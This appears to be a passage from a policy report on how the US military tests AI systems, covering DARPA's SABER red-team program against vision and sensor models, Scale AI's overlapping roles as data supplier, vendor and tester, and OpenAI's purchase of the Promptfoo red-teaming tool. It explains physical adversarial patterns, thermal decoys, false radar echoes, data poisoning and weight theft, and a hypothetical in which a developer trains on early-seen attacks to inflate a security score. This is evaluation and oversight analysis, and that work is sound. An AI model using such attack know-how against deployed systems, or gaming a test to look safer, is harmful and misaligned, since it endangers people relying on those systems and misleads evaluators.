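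A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated, just as an attack library on a classified network does. The vendor therefore has to add new attacks, and it should report their results separately so that results from the original set stay comparable over time.

CDAO plans to turn the clinicians' findings into benchmark datasets. Clinicians would find failures that no library contained, and software would check every later model for them, provided the contract let the government reuse the findings. The set would need more than 800 items to detect small changes, and clinicians would have to write clear rules for judging each answer. The department could also keep part of the set secret from developers, as its operational testers already do with test data for other kinds of AI. It could send clinicians back to look for new failures whenever a model takes on a new task.

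## Testing military vision and sensor models: DARPA's SABER program

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, has a two-year program called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). Its goal is to build a red team that can attack military vision and sensor models under realistic conditions. Military clinicians could attack a medical chatbot by typing into it, but to fool a model that picks out vehicles in drone video, an enemy usually has to change something the camera will see. That change has to keep working as distance, weather and movement vary.

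DARPA gives two reasons for the program on its *SABER* web page. The Pentagon has only a limited ability to check deployed AI systems for weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Researchers have also tested attacks on AI mostly in simulations or controlled physical settings, so the risk on a battlefield remains largely unknown.

The program's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, went further, telling prospective bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist". He wrote that the Pentagon had no guidelines for certifying AI red teams, no test ground for attacks that mix physical and digital methods, no adequate tools, and no worked-out procedures. If he is right, testers have had to meet the 2024 test manual's live-fire requirements for AI without suitable tools or ranges.

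### Why laboratory results may mislead

DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, criticizes two common assumptions in published research. Researchers often give themselves full access to the model's weights, which lets them calculate exactly how to alter an image. They also tend to alter single digital images, where they control every pixel, instead of objects in front of a moving camera. DARPA therefore treats the published results as an upper bound on what an enemy could achieve.

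This is reasonable for one attack used alone, but an enemy can combine attacks. For instance, a hacker could steal the weights of a drone's model, and an engineer could use them to design a better pattern for hiding a truck. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said that nobody had fully explored how an adversary could combine such weaknesses "to cause real harm on the battlefield". An army that has broken into the drone maker's network may achieve higher success rates than the published ones, though a pattern taped to a truck in the rain may do worse.

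### From a printed pattern to a wrong decision

A jailbreak reaches a chatbot exactly as the attacker typed it. A pattern on a truck has to pass through several steps before it affects a decision:

1. A printer or painter reproduces the design, usually with slightly different colors.
2. Sunlight, shade, rain or dirt changes how the surface looks.
3. The camera records the truck from some distance and angle, perhaps with motion blur.
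4. The camera's software corrects and compresses the picture.
5. The model interprets each frame, and tracking software combines the results over time.

The pattern can lose some of its effect at every step. DARPA suggests that bidders might work on the first two steps, for example with a glare-resistant printing material that reproduces colors accurately.

An attacker's pattern can fail just because the camera is too far away. Suppose a drone's camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide and has a 60-degree field of view. A panel half a meter wide covers about 42 pixels at 20 meters but only about 4 at 200 meters, too few to show any detail. The panel would have to be ten times as wide to cover as many pixels at 200 meters. A zoom lens would change these numbers, and the attacker may not know which lens the drone has.

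Eykholt and colleagues measured some of the drop in attack success outside the laboratory in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), which Bastian cites. They put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier misread it in every laboratory photo and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. The drop was small, but the researchers had full access to the classifier, and a flat road sign is easier to prepare than a truck that a drone may see from any side.

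Tracking reduces the effect further. Suppose a pattern hides a truck in 85 percent of frames, and the tracking software reports a truck when the model detects one in at least three of ten frames. If the frames were independent, the software would report the truck about 18 percent of the time in any block of ten frames. At 30 frames per second, it would have about an 86 percent chance of finding the truck within three and a half seconds. Real frames are not independent, because a bad viewing angle can last for many frames, so the truck might stay hidden longer. A success rate per frame can therefore differ greatly from a success rate per flight, and a buyer needs to know which one a vendor is reporting.

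Attackers also learn faster against a chatbot, because they can send thousands of prompts and read every answer. Someone painting trucks to fool a drone may get only a few chances and never see the model's output, unless they have a copy of the model or a captured drone to practice on.

### Visible light, infrared and radar

A visible-light camera records reflected light, so an attacker can use ink, paint, stickers or a projector. The main difficulty is that the light keeps changing. According to Bastian, SABER's ground vehicle carries its own lights, while its drone relies on available light, so the same pattern may look quite different to each.

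A thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects give off. Two colors of ordinary paint at the same temperature look much alike to it, so a printed pattern that fools a visible-light camera may not show up. The attacker needs a heat source, or materials that hold or give off heat differently. The effect also changes during the day as the sun warms a truck and its engine cools. A convincing decoy tank has to be warm in the right places. Bastian's presentation illustrates the kind of attack DARPA has in mind with an invented example, not a test result, in which a decoy and camouflage confuse an infrared target recognition system.

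Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, which depend on an object's shape and material but not its color. A small metal reflector can return as strong an echo as a much larger object, and absorbent material can weaken the echo of a real vehicle. An attacker can also transmit false echoes. Armies used all these methods against radar long before AI, and SABER includes them only where they affect the AI. A false echo that makes the model report a wall would count, but jamming that only breaks a drone's radio link to its operator probably would not.

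DARPA expects SABER's ground vehicle to have visible-light and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The drone will probably have only the two kinds of camera. When a bidder asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough, DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team would have to consider effects on several sensors.

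Extra sensors do not always make a vehicle safer from attack. A painted hole in the road might fool the camera, but the lidar would measure flat ground. A vehicle that stops whenever any sensor reports an obstacle would still stop for the painted hole. Requiring the sensors to agree would prevent this, but an enemy could then hide a real obstacle by fooling a single sensor. Testing the camera's model alone would not reveal either problem.

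SABER will also leave some important sensor models untested. Only the ground vehicle exercise includes radar, so the results will be of little help in assessing, for example, a model for detecting ships in satellite radar images.

### How the exercises work

DARPA has divided the participants into three groups. Contractors develop attack tools, and one of them combines everyone's tools into a single kit. Existing research teams supply the vehicles and drones. A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and nonprofit research centers, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the contractors' help, and measures the damage.

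DARPA wants skills in physical attacks, attacks on AI models, hacking, and electronic warfare, which disrupts or deceives sensors with radio waves or light. A company did not need all four. DARPA told bidders that a team with only hacking skills could compete, because the agency would combine the winners into one red team. It also encouraged bidders to find partners in physical security, computer vision and robotics. DARPA said experience red-teaming language models was "likely" to have some relevance, but the program does not cover language models.

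Each of the two exercises lasts nine months, with week-long experiments in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first exercise, a ground vehicle drives itself across rough terrain and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, a drone flies reconnaissance and strike missions and the red team tries to make them fail. Organizers will not give the red team passwords or install backdoors beforehand, so it has to gain access on its own.

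DARPA also plans to vary what the attackers know, from full access to the model's weights down to what it calls "hidden-box" access, which presumably means they cannot even query the model. This comparison could help a program office choose a defense. If attacks work only when the red team has the weights, the office should spend its money on keeping them secret, but if attacks work almost as well without the weights, it needs a more robust model.

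The experiments also involve human supervisors, and DARPA intends to test how much it matters whether an attack is easy to notice. A bright pattern that hides a truck from a model could make the truck obvious to a soldier watching the video.

### How DARPA scores an attack

The program has a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

effectiveness = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The weights a, b and c sum to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in a given exercise. A cheap, fast attack that greatly reduces performance gets a high score.

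If the vehicle normally averages 20 kilometers per hour and an attack slows it to 10, P is 0.5. If T is 0.4, C is 0.3 and the weights are equal, the three average 0.4 and the score is 2.5. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40 percent from the first experiment to the last, in this example from 2.5 to 3.5.

The red team could meet this target without slowing the vehicle any further. Halving the time and the cost, to 0.2 and 0.15, would raise the score to about 3.53. That would be progress, since an enemy also cares about time and cost, but someone who saw only the score might think the attacks had become more damaging. DARPA should report the three factors alongside the score.

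Average speed is also a poor measure of some dangers. An attack that makes the vehicle overlook a ditch might not slow it until it crashes. In the drone exercise, a strike on the wrong building and a drone that turns back early would both count as failed missions, although the first is much worse. Testers of a targeting system would need to count wrong targets separately from missed ones.

The first experiment in each exercise may be the most informative for buyers of commercial tools. During that month, the government team will set a baseline using only existing tools and procedures. The result will show how much damage today's methods can do to a real vehicle, and later experiments will show how much the specially developed tools add.

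### The contractors and the wait for results

Three contractors are publicly known. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported awards of $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million to BAE Systems, and said DARPA might make more awards. Kitware (2026), an employee-owned research software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. Kitware leads work on physical-world attacks, with help from Scientific Systems Company, which specializes in autonomous systems. The three awards total about $12.6 million. Public sources don't make clear which contractor is responsible for combining the tools.

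DARPA told bidders that it wanted SABER to assess vulnerabilities, not develop defenses, although Kitware's announcement describes the work partly as developing techniques to "protect against" attacks. The red team will tell the developers what it finds, but fixing the problems is outside the program.

None of the three is a commercial AI security specialist like HiddenLayer, partly because of the entry rules. Lead bidders needed at least three key managers with secret clearances and a plan for cleared facilities within 90 days of the award. Everyone who attends an exercise also needs a secret clearance, and DARPA warned that a scattered, crowdsourced team would be hard to use because the attacks take place on site. Competition was also stiff, with 51 bids submitted to DARPA, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026).

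The form of the contracts suggests DARPA did not think it could buy these tools ready-made. The notice of BAE's award, reprinted in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), describes the work as non-commercial research "beyond the current state of the art". The government reimburses BAE's costs and adds a fixed fee, since nobody could estimate the effort well enough to set a price. This is fairly weak evidence about the market because DARPA routinely uses such contracts for research.

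Lockheed Martin and BAE also build weapons and autonomous systems, so their engineers could learn about flaws in a competitor's vehicle or help attack a product similar to their own. The program limits the second problem by separating the work. Contractors make the tools, and the government team runs the attacks and measures the results, so no contractor evaluates a system in which it has an interest. The government team has a stake in the score, because DARPA applies the formula to the whole red team, but a measurement of a vehicle's speed is harder to skew than a judgment about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful.

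DARPA planned to start in November 2025, but the Lockheed Martin and BAE contracts began on February 1, 2026. Under the timetable in the call for proposals, the first exercise would run from about June 2026 to February 2027, and the second until November 2027. No results appear to be public yet. Many may stay secret because much of the work is classified and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

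The delay matters because DARPA chose systems that the military could deploy within one to three years, and some may reach troops before the program ends in early 2028. The agency hopes to hand its methods to an Army office that supplies simulated threats, US Cyber Command, and the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Director's office has lost many of its staff since DARPA drew up the plan, so it may struggle to use a new toolkit. Bastian eventually wants software that would take a description of a system and recommend which attacks to try, which could help.

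### What existing products can test

Vendors can fairly say that much of their work also applies to perception models. File scanning, for instance, works the same way whether a model reads text or infrared images. Bastian lists eight places where an enemy could attack a system like the one on a drone, and the enemy would reach most of them through computers or data links. These include the training database, the model itself, the feeds that carry sensor data, and any interface that lets an outsider query the model. Access controls and monitoring help protect all of these. They also make physical attacks harder by helping keep the model's weights secret.

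But none of these products tests whether a decoy fools a targeting system. A model from an honest supplier, delivered in a clean file over a secure network, can still mistake painted plywood for a tank. The table shows how each attack depends on the sensor and what kind of test or protection would address it.

| Attack | Visible-light camera | Thermal camera | Radar | Suitable test or protection |
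|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the model file | Possible | Possible | Possible | File scanning |
| Poisoned training data | Possible | Possible | Possible | Data access controls, backdoor detection |
| Theft of the weights | Possible | Possible | Possible | Access controls, query monitoring |
| Printed or painted pattern | Effective if the light and distance suit it | Weak unless the material changes the heat pattern | Little effect from color | Simulated images, then a field trial |
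| Decoy vehicle | Must look right | Must be warm in the right places | Must return a similar echo | Field trial with the real sensor |
| False signals | Bright light or projection | Heat source | Transmitted echoes | Field trial on a suitable range |

In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said companies were concentrating on generative AI and were "not focused on classic machine learning" in battlefield systems. He was giving an opinion, not reporting a product survey, and he has a reason to stress a gap that his own program would fill. His description fits Protect AI's offerings, but MORSECORP's Army contract and HiddenLayer's research with the University at Buffalo are at least partial exceptions.

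An office comparing products should ask each vendor about every row of the table, because the manual is often not enough to tell what a tool supports. If the manual limits a tool to text models, the vendor does not support tests on infrared images. If the manual never mentions infrared, the tool may or may not handle it, and the office should ask for a demonstration on its own footage. Even a tool that accepts infrared images may only alter pixel values in a stored image, which is very different from testing with a physical warm decoy in a field.

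Free tools can cover some of the early work. When Bastian told bidders that no adequate tools existed for operational red-teaming, he linked to two that researchers already use: Microsoft's Counterfit and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that generates attacks on many kinds of model. An earlier DARPA program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), supported the toolbox and produced Armory, a public platform for testing models against such attacks, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches in everyday scenes. These tools are useful to vendors and government testers, but they work on stored data and cannot replace a trial with the real sensor.

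The Army office with the vehicle detector could test it without waiting for SABER. It could use the toolbox to design patterns against its own model, paste them into recorded drone footage at different sizes and angles, and discard any that don't fool the model. It could then print the best few, fix them to a truck, and fly the drone past at several heights, in sun and in rain, with an unmarked truck alongside for comparison. The office should count how often the whole system loses or misidentifies each truck per flight, and repeat the flights with the thermal camera. A vendor could do this work if the contract paid for a truck, a drone and flights in different weather as well as a software license.

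## Scale AI as data supplier, platform seller and tester

Before the Army office's vehicle detector could learn to find trucks, people had to look at thousands of images and mark what each one showed. Scale AI, based in San Francisco, sells this work, called labeling or annotation. It also sells finished AI products and software for building and testing models to the military, so an office can buy the training data, the model and the test from one company.

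Scale's defense labeling goes back to at least September 2020, when the Army awarded it $90.8 million for research that included producing annotated datasets, according to GovCon Wire.

### The 2024 test framework

On February 20, 2024, Scale announced a one-year contract with CDAO to build a framework for testing language models. Demarest (2024) reported that the announcement gave no dollar value.

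Testers check an image model's answers against "ground truth", the correct answer for each image. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* explains why this is harder for a language model, which can give five answers that are all roughly accurate but differ in meaning. Scale therefore planned to write questions and good sample answers with help from Defense Department insiders, and to put each question and answer through several layers of review. Testers would keep these sets out of the models' training data. They would use the results to write model cards, short documents that describe how well a model performs and what uses it suits, and would automate the tests to give each new model a quick first assessment.

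Scale AI said in its press release that it would build the benchmarks into its own testing platform. An office might then need Scale's software to run tests that the government had paid for.

None of the benchmarks or model cards appears to be public. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), a December review of the department's work on generative AI, mentions neither Scale nor the framework. It lists "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technology's current problems and recommends placing test teams in pilot projects. The summary is only three pages long and came out about two months before the contract was due to end, which may explain the omissions. CDAO had good reason to keep the benchmark questions secret, because developers may train on published ones, even by accident, but it could have published the method and the general results.

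In November 2024 Scale launched Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 language model tuned for military users. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Scale's Dan Tadross traced the model partly to testing and experiments with combatant commands and a Marine Corps school. Commercial models had refused to discuss warfare planning even on classified networks, so Scale trained one that would. Some of this testing may have been outside the CDAO contract, but Scale was learning what the military wanted from a language model while helping to write the military's tests, an opportunity its competitors did not have.

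### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Scale AI announced a $99 million Army contract for labeling, model development and improvement, and testing through August 2030 (Scale AI, 2025). Scale also holds the main contract for Thunderforge, a Defense Innovation Unit project that uses AI for military planning.

CDAO signed a five-year agreement with Scale in September 2025, worth up to $100 million. This followed two and a half years of prototype agreements, according to *From Prototype to Production* (Harris, 2025). Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025) reported that the first project was a $40.7 million order for data prepared for AI.

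In May 2026 CDAO raised the ceiling to $500 million. The demand seems to be real. Tadross said the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the original deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Under this other transaction agreement, any defense office can order the following without a new competition:

- **Data Engine:** labeled data and a platform for building, testing and deploying computer vision models. Scale trains its annotators to read military infrared and radar images.
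- **GenAI Platform:** software that government staff can use to fine-tune, test and deploy generative models on classified networks.
- **Donovan:** an assistant that helps analysts and commanders draw conclusions from large collections of documents. Defense Llama is available only inside Donovan.
- **Engineering sprints:** short custom projects in data or software, with agreed deliverables.

The agreement includes testing as a function of the two platforms, not as a separate item, and government staff could run the tests themselves, so it does not make Scale the Pentagon's official evaluator of models. But it makes Scale the easiest choice. Harris says prices are already negotiated and CDAO pays part of the cost. An office that wants an outside tester has to arrange a separate purchase, probably without that subsidy.

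### Meta's stake and the other developers

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale. According to Fortune (2025), Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta but stayed on Scale's board, and Scale said it would remain independent. Meta's shares carry no votes, which limits its formal control, but its stake gives it nearly half of any rise in Scale's value. A Chinese financial news report from December 2026, Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), described Wang as both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, so the person responsible for Meta's models chairs the board of a company that may test them.

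Scale also prepares training data for Meta's competitors. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) names Google and OpenAI, and Scale's 2024 press release lists Anthropic, Cohere and Microsoft among the organizations that trust it. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that several customers that compete with Meta paused their business after the deal. Scale has since concentrated on large companies and government agencies. This focus gives it a strong reason to protect its reputation at the Pentagon, but also a reason to please offices that want to deploy a model quickly.

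These ties could compromise a test, because Scale may have labeled the model's training data or built the product, or the developer may be a customer or part-owner of Scale.

### Testing a model trained on Scale's labels

If annotators make the same mistake in the training images and the test images, the model learns the mistake and the test counts it as correct.

Suppose each of 1,000 test images shows either a cargo truck or a rocket launcher. Annotators label 100 launchers under tarpaulins as trucks, the same mistake they made in the training images. A model that matches 980 of the labels, including all 100 wrong ones, scores 98 percent but classifies only 880 images, or 88 percent, correctly. Most of its errors are on hidden launchers, which an enemy would particularly want it to miss.

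The office might also reject a better model. Suppose model B, trained on other data, recognizes 60 of the covered launchers and makes only 10 mistakes on the other 900 images.

| | Matches among 900 correct labels | Matches among 100 wrong labels | Score on the test | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, trained on the same mistake | 880 | 100 | 98% | 88% |
| Model B, trained on other data | 890 | 40 | 93% | 95% |

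Model B loses points on the test for each covered launcher it identifies correctly.

Random mistakes lower a model's score instead. If the annotators had mislabeled 100 images at random, a model could not have learned to repeat the errors, and one that was right 98 percent of the time would have scored only about 88 percent. An office that knows its annotators are wrong 10 percent of the time therefore can't tell whether a score is too high or too low unless it also knows whether the errors follow a pattern the model could have learned.

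Test images can be new to a model and still have the same labeling mistake as its training images, so keeping the two sets separate, as the Pentagon's 2024 test manual requires, does not solve the problem. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists a tool from MORSE that splits a dataset into training and test sets without bias between subgroups. If the same annotators labeled all the images, an unbiased split would put about the same share of mislabeled launchers in each set.

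The Army's use of labeling creates this risk. In Scale's September 2025 announcement, Shuowen Hu of the Army Research Laboratory said that labeling supports "model training and evaluation" for aided target recognition, software that points out possible targets to soldiers. The $99 million Army contract also puts labeling, model development and testing under one vendor. It is not public whether the same annotators or instructions produced both the training and test labels, and no shared error has been publicly identified in a military model trained on Scale's data.

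### Testing Scale's own product

Scale reported that Defense Llama had been evaluated on benchmarks specific to the Defense Department, according to Maginative's *Scale AI and Meta Introduce Defense Llama*. Scale presumably ran the evaluation. If the benchmarks came from the CDAO project, the company wrote the questions, tuned the model and graded the answers. It is not public whether any command relied on these results in deciding to use the model.

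When a company tests its own product, it also chooses the criteria for success. At the launch, Tadross asked Defense Llama and another commercial model which munition to use against a hardened structure near a civilian facility. Defense Llama gave a long answer, while the other model apologized and declined to answer. Scale had trained Defense Llama to refuse less often, so a test that gave credit for any relevant answer would have favored it.

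The Intercept (2024) asked munitions experts about a similar answer that Scale displayed on its website. Trevor Ball, a former Army explosives technician, found factual errors, including a recommendation to use a type of 500-pound bomb that the US does not have. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said the answer failed to choose a weapon that suited the target and limited civilian deaths. Scale replied that a hypothetical example on a website did not represent the deployed model, and later added the caption "for demo purposes only". That is a fair defense of the deployed model, which the experts could not test, but Scale still chose to advertise an answer in which people with no stake in the product found serious errors.

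Under the 2026 agreement an office could order Donovan and then use Scale's other software to test it. No such case is publicly known.

### Testing a customer's or part-owner's model

Defense Llama is another example, because Meta developed the underlying model and was already a Scale investor when Scale tuned it, as Fortune (2024) noted. The Pentagon record contains less about other developers' models. CDAO's 2024 project was to evaluate existing language models. If Scale tested the leading ones, it almost certainly tested its own customers' products, but no results have been published to confirm this. Under the 2026 agreement, an office could also ask Scale to help it choose between a Meta model and a competitor's, but there is no known example.

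The clearest example is DualChem, a test of how models handle chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale developed it with the Commerce Department's CAISI (now CAISSI) and released it in October 2026. Scale ran the 600 questions on about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). These almost certainly included models from Scale's customers. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. They also usually answered questions that they had identified as potentially dangerous. The results are unflattering for the industry, and there is no sign that Scale favored anyone. However, a company that both writes such a test and supplies training data could help a favored developer without changing any scores, by selling it data on the same topics.

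### Scale's case for doing both

Scale's strongest argument is its expertise. Only people who can read radar images can judge whether a model has interpreted them correctly, and Scale has trained people for this work at its center in St. Louis. Scale also already handles the military images and documents that both good test questions and good training data come from.

Scale also has the advantage of access, because its products already run on secret and top-secret networks. The company announced in 2023 that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps was using its system on a classified network.

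Scale also says its work strengthens the government's own judgment. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the government "has to be the one to make the analysis" and the policy decisions. He also said governments need their own tests, built from data that models have never seen. The government chose chemistry as DualChem's subject. Once a benchmark exists, government staff can run it on each new model and compare the results.

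Repeatable tests make it harder for a vendor to misreport a score, but if the labels are wrong, the model in the truck example will still score 98 percent every time. Expertise does not remove this risk, because experts with the same training and instructions can make the same mistake.

Another difficulty is that test scores can overstate a model's improvement when Scale uses the test results to choose training data. Scale AI's *Public Sector Test & Evaluation for Computer Vision and Large Language Models* offers test sets that allow "precise improvements via new training data". Suppose a model fails 100 of 500 questions, for a score of 80 percent. Scale writes training examples close to the failed questions, and the model then passes 90 of those questions, raising its score to 98 percent. On 500 new questions it might score only 85 percent, a gain of 5 points instead of 18.

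### Checking the results independently

To check the truck labels, the office could have another company relabel a random 200 of the 1,000 images, using its own instructions, and send any disagreements to an expert. If the expert found 20 wrong labels, the true error rate would probably be between 7 and 15 percent. Scale has qualified competitors. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) reports that Enabled Intelligence beat it to a seven-year contract, worth up to $708 million, for labeling defense and intelligence data.

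Separate labeling works only if the new annotators make different mistakes. If they relabeled all 1,000 images but also mistook 70 of the 100 covered launchers for trucks, the model would still score 95 percent, seven points too high. The office could avoid this by filming vehicles whose identity it already knows, for example by parking a launcher under a tarpaulin on a test range and flying the drone past. This is harder to do for enemy vehicles that the US knows only from intelligence images.

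Government control of the test set addresses a different problem by keeping the questions from developers, who then cannot train on them. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a central collection of benchmarks under CDAO and another $10 million for testing, part of it to build benchmarks in-house. The government should hold the annotators' instructions and the scoring software as well as the questions and answers, so that it can run the test without Scale's platform. If Scale wrote the test, its staff will still know the questions. The contract could bar those staff from preparing training data for the models under test, and the government could replace questions once developers have used the results to improve a model. However, keeping the test secret does not correct wrong labels and may make them harder for outsiders to find.

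A second tester is most useful where Scale built the product or has a financial tie to its developer. The government is the obvious choice, though cuts to its operational test office limit what it can take on. Government staff or another contractor could use software already on CDAO's list, from Kitware and MIT, that alters images to test whether a model still works under different conditions.

The second tester should receive the model and a description of its task, but not Scale's questions or labels. With 200 new images, a drop in the model's score from 98 to 88 percent would almost never happen by chance. The new images might be harder, so each tester should also label a sample of the other's images without seeing the original labels. One percent of Scale's first data order under the 2025 agreement would provide about $400,000 for this check.

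## Conflict-of-interest rules and OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

On March 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose free software attacks and scores language models from many developers. An office that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with Google's or Anthropic's now depends on a tool that one of the competitors controls. Federal contracting law has rules for such conflicts, but they don't cover every way the Pentagon buys tests. Congress ordered an update to the rules in 2022, and it was still unfinished in late 2026.

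### What OpenAI bought and what it promised

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024 to help developers test AI applications. They wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the software and that 130,000 used it each month. The company had 23 employees. Neither side disclosed the terms of the purchase, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

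OpenAI (2026) plans to build Promptfoo's software into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents. Frontier customers will get automated tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks and misuse of tools. They will be able to buy the model, the platform and the security tests from the same company.

Both companies promised to keep developing the open-source version, and The Next Web reported a pledge to keep its current license. OpenAI did not promise support for competing models in its announcement, but Promptfoo's founders wrote that the software would "continue to support a diverse range of providers and models". OpenAI has so far acted in line with that statement. In June 2026 it began closing Evals, its own testing product, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. Its guide for customers making the change describes the choice of model provider as a setting in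 Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026).

Open code helps protect users because anyone can read the attacks and scoring rules and see whether any favor OpenAI. Users can also run the code on a private machine and continue a separate version if OpenAI neglects its competitors' models.

An advantage from seeing new attacks early would be harder to spot. Suppose Promptfoo is about to release 1,000 new attacks, and 10 percent of them work on both OpenAI's model and a competitor's. OpenAI's engineers see 600 of them early and train their model until only 1 percent of those still work. On release day, 46 attacks work on OpenAI's model (6 of the 600 and 40 of the other 400) and 100 work on the competitor's. OpenAI's model looks more than twice as secure, though it may be no better against attacks outside the set. The competitor could catch up by training on the published attacks, but an office that compared the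 models that week would be misled.

There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. But neither company promised to keep Promptfoo's staff apart from the people who train OpenAI's models, and the founders cited access to OpenAI's research as a reason for the sale. They plan to integrate their technology "within the model and infrastructure layers", which will probably make the product better but less independent.

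No defense use of Promptfoo is publicly documented. Its founders say teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 rely on it, but neither announcement names a military customer. Since the software is free to download, a defense office or contractor could use it without leaving a public record. The Pentagon has reason to consider it, because military staff already use ChatGPT and other commercial models, and Promptfoo's file scanner did well in Ali and Case's tests.

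### Three kinds of conflict

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) says that a contractor has an organizational conflict of interest if its other activities or relationships could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage over other bidders. The usual division into three kinds goes back to a 1995 decision by GAO, which rules on bidders' protests as well as auditing agencies. The Department of Defense cited that decision, *Aetna Government Health Plans*, when it proposed its own conflict rules in 2010. A proposal to revise the FAR, in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), defines each kind:

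- **Impaired objectivity:** the contractor or an affiliate has an interest that gives it an incentive to provide less than impartial advice. A company that tests its owner's chatbot has this conflict.
- **Biased ground rules:** the contractor's work on one government contract influences the requirements or selection criteria for another. A vendor might write the benchmark that decides which chatbot an agency buys, then offer its own chatbot.
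- **Unequal access to information:** the contractor has information from the government that other bidders lack. A red team might learn which attacks most worry a military command, then use that knowledge in a bid to supply guardrails.

Ordinary experience does not count as a conflict. HiddenLayer probably learned a lot about Air Force models during its research contracts, and the proposal would treat that knowledge as a "natural advantage" unless another factor made it unfair.

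The definition of unequal access covers only information that the government provides. If a bank used a Promptfoo service to test a model made by one of OpenAI's competitors and OpenAI saw the results, OpenAI could learn about the model's weaknesses without creating an unequal-access conflict. The bank would have to protect itself in its own contract.

### Avoiding, limiting, reducing or waiving a conflict

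The contracting officer, who signs for the agency, must deal with a significant conflict before awarding the contract. One way is to avoid the conflict by excluding a bidder, rewriting the task so that it doesn't require subjective judgment, or asking more than one contractor for advice. Counting how many of 1,000 fixed attacks make a chatbot reveal a password requires much less judgment than rating how dangerous its medical advice is, so the counting task is safer to give to a vendor with a conflict.

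The officer can also limit the contractor's future work. For example, a company that writes a benchmark might agree that for two years it will not sell the agency any model chosen with that benchmark. Under the proposal, such a limit must end on a set date or after a specified event.

Mitigation reduces a conflict without removing it. The contractor submits a plan, and under the proposal an approved plan becomes part of the contract, so violating it would be a breach. Many plans include a firewall, which keeps information from passing between two groups in a company. Firewalls can address unequal access to information but, as GAO has held, do little for impaired objectivity. A tester who never speaks to the company's model developers still works for a company that profits from a good result.

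If none of these methods is practical, the Federal Register proposal allows the agency head to waive the requirement in writing. The agency head may delegate this decision no lower than the head of the agency's contracting office.

### A reform that has taken more than fifteen years

The current rules are in Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which partly implements a 1988 defense spending law. One provision bars a contractor from evaluating its own or a competitor's offers to the government without safeguards. The subpart gives examples of conflicts but no standard contract clauses, so each contracting officer has to write them.

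The government tried to modernize these rules in April 2011 and formally gave up in March 2021. Congress then passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, signed on December 27, 2022, after an outcry over a consultancy that had advised drug companies and their federal regulator at the same time, according to Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*. Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025) explains that the act told the officials who write the FAR to provide better definitions, examples and clauses by June 2024, but set no new standards itself.

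Those officials published their proposal on January 15, 2025, and accepted comments until March 17. The proposal would move the rules from Part 9, on contractors' qualifications, to Part 3, on business ethics. It would also require bidders to disclose all relevant information about conflicts, and contractors to report new conflicts promptly.

Before the proposal was final, an executive order in April 2025 directed a rewrite of the whole FAR, and agencies began using interim versions of each part. Schwabe's *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025) shows that the interim Part 9 keeps subpart 9.5, including the section on evaluation services. The interim Part 3 does not include the proposed rules, and the Department of Commerce's *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025) says "subsequent policy" will address them. The proposal was still on the government's regulatory agenda in September 2025, according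 to the Federal Register (2025).

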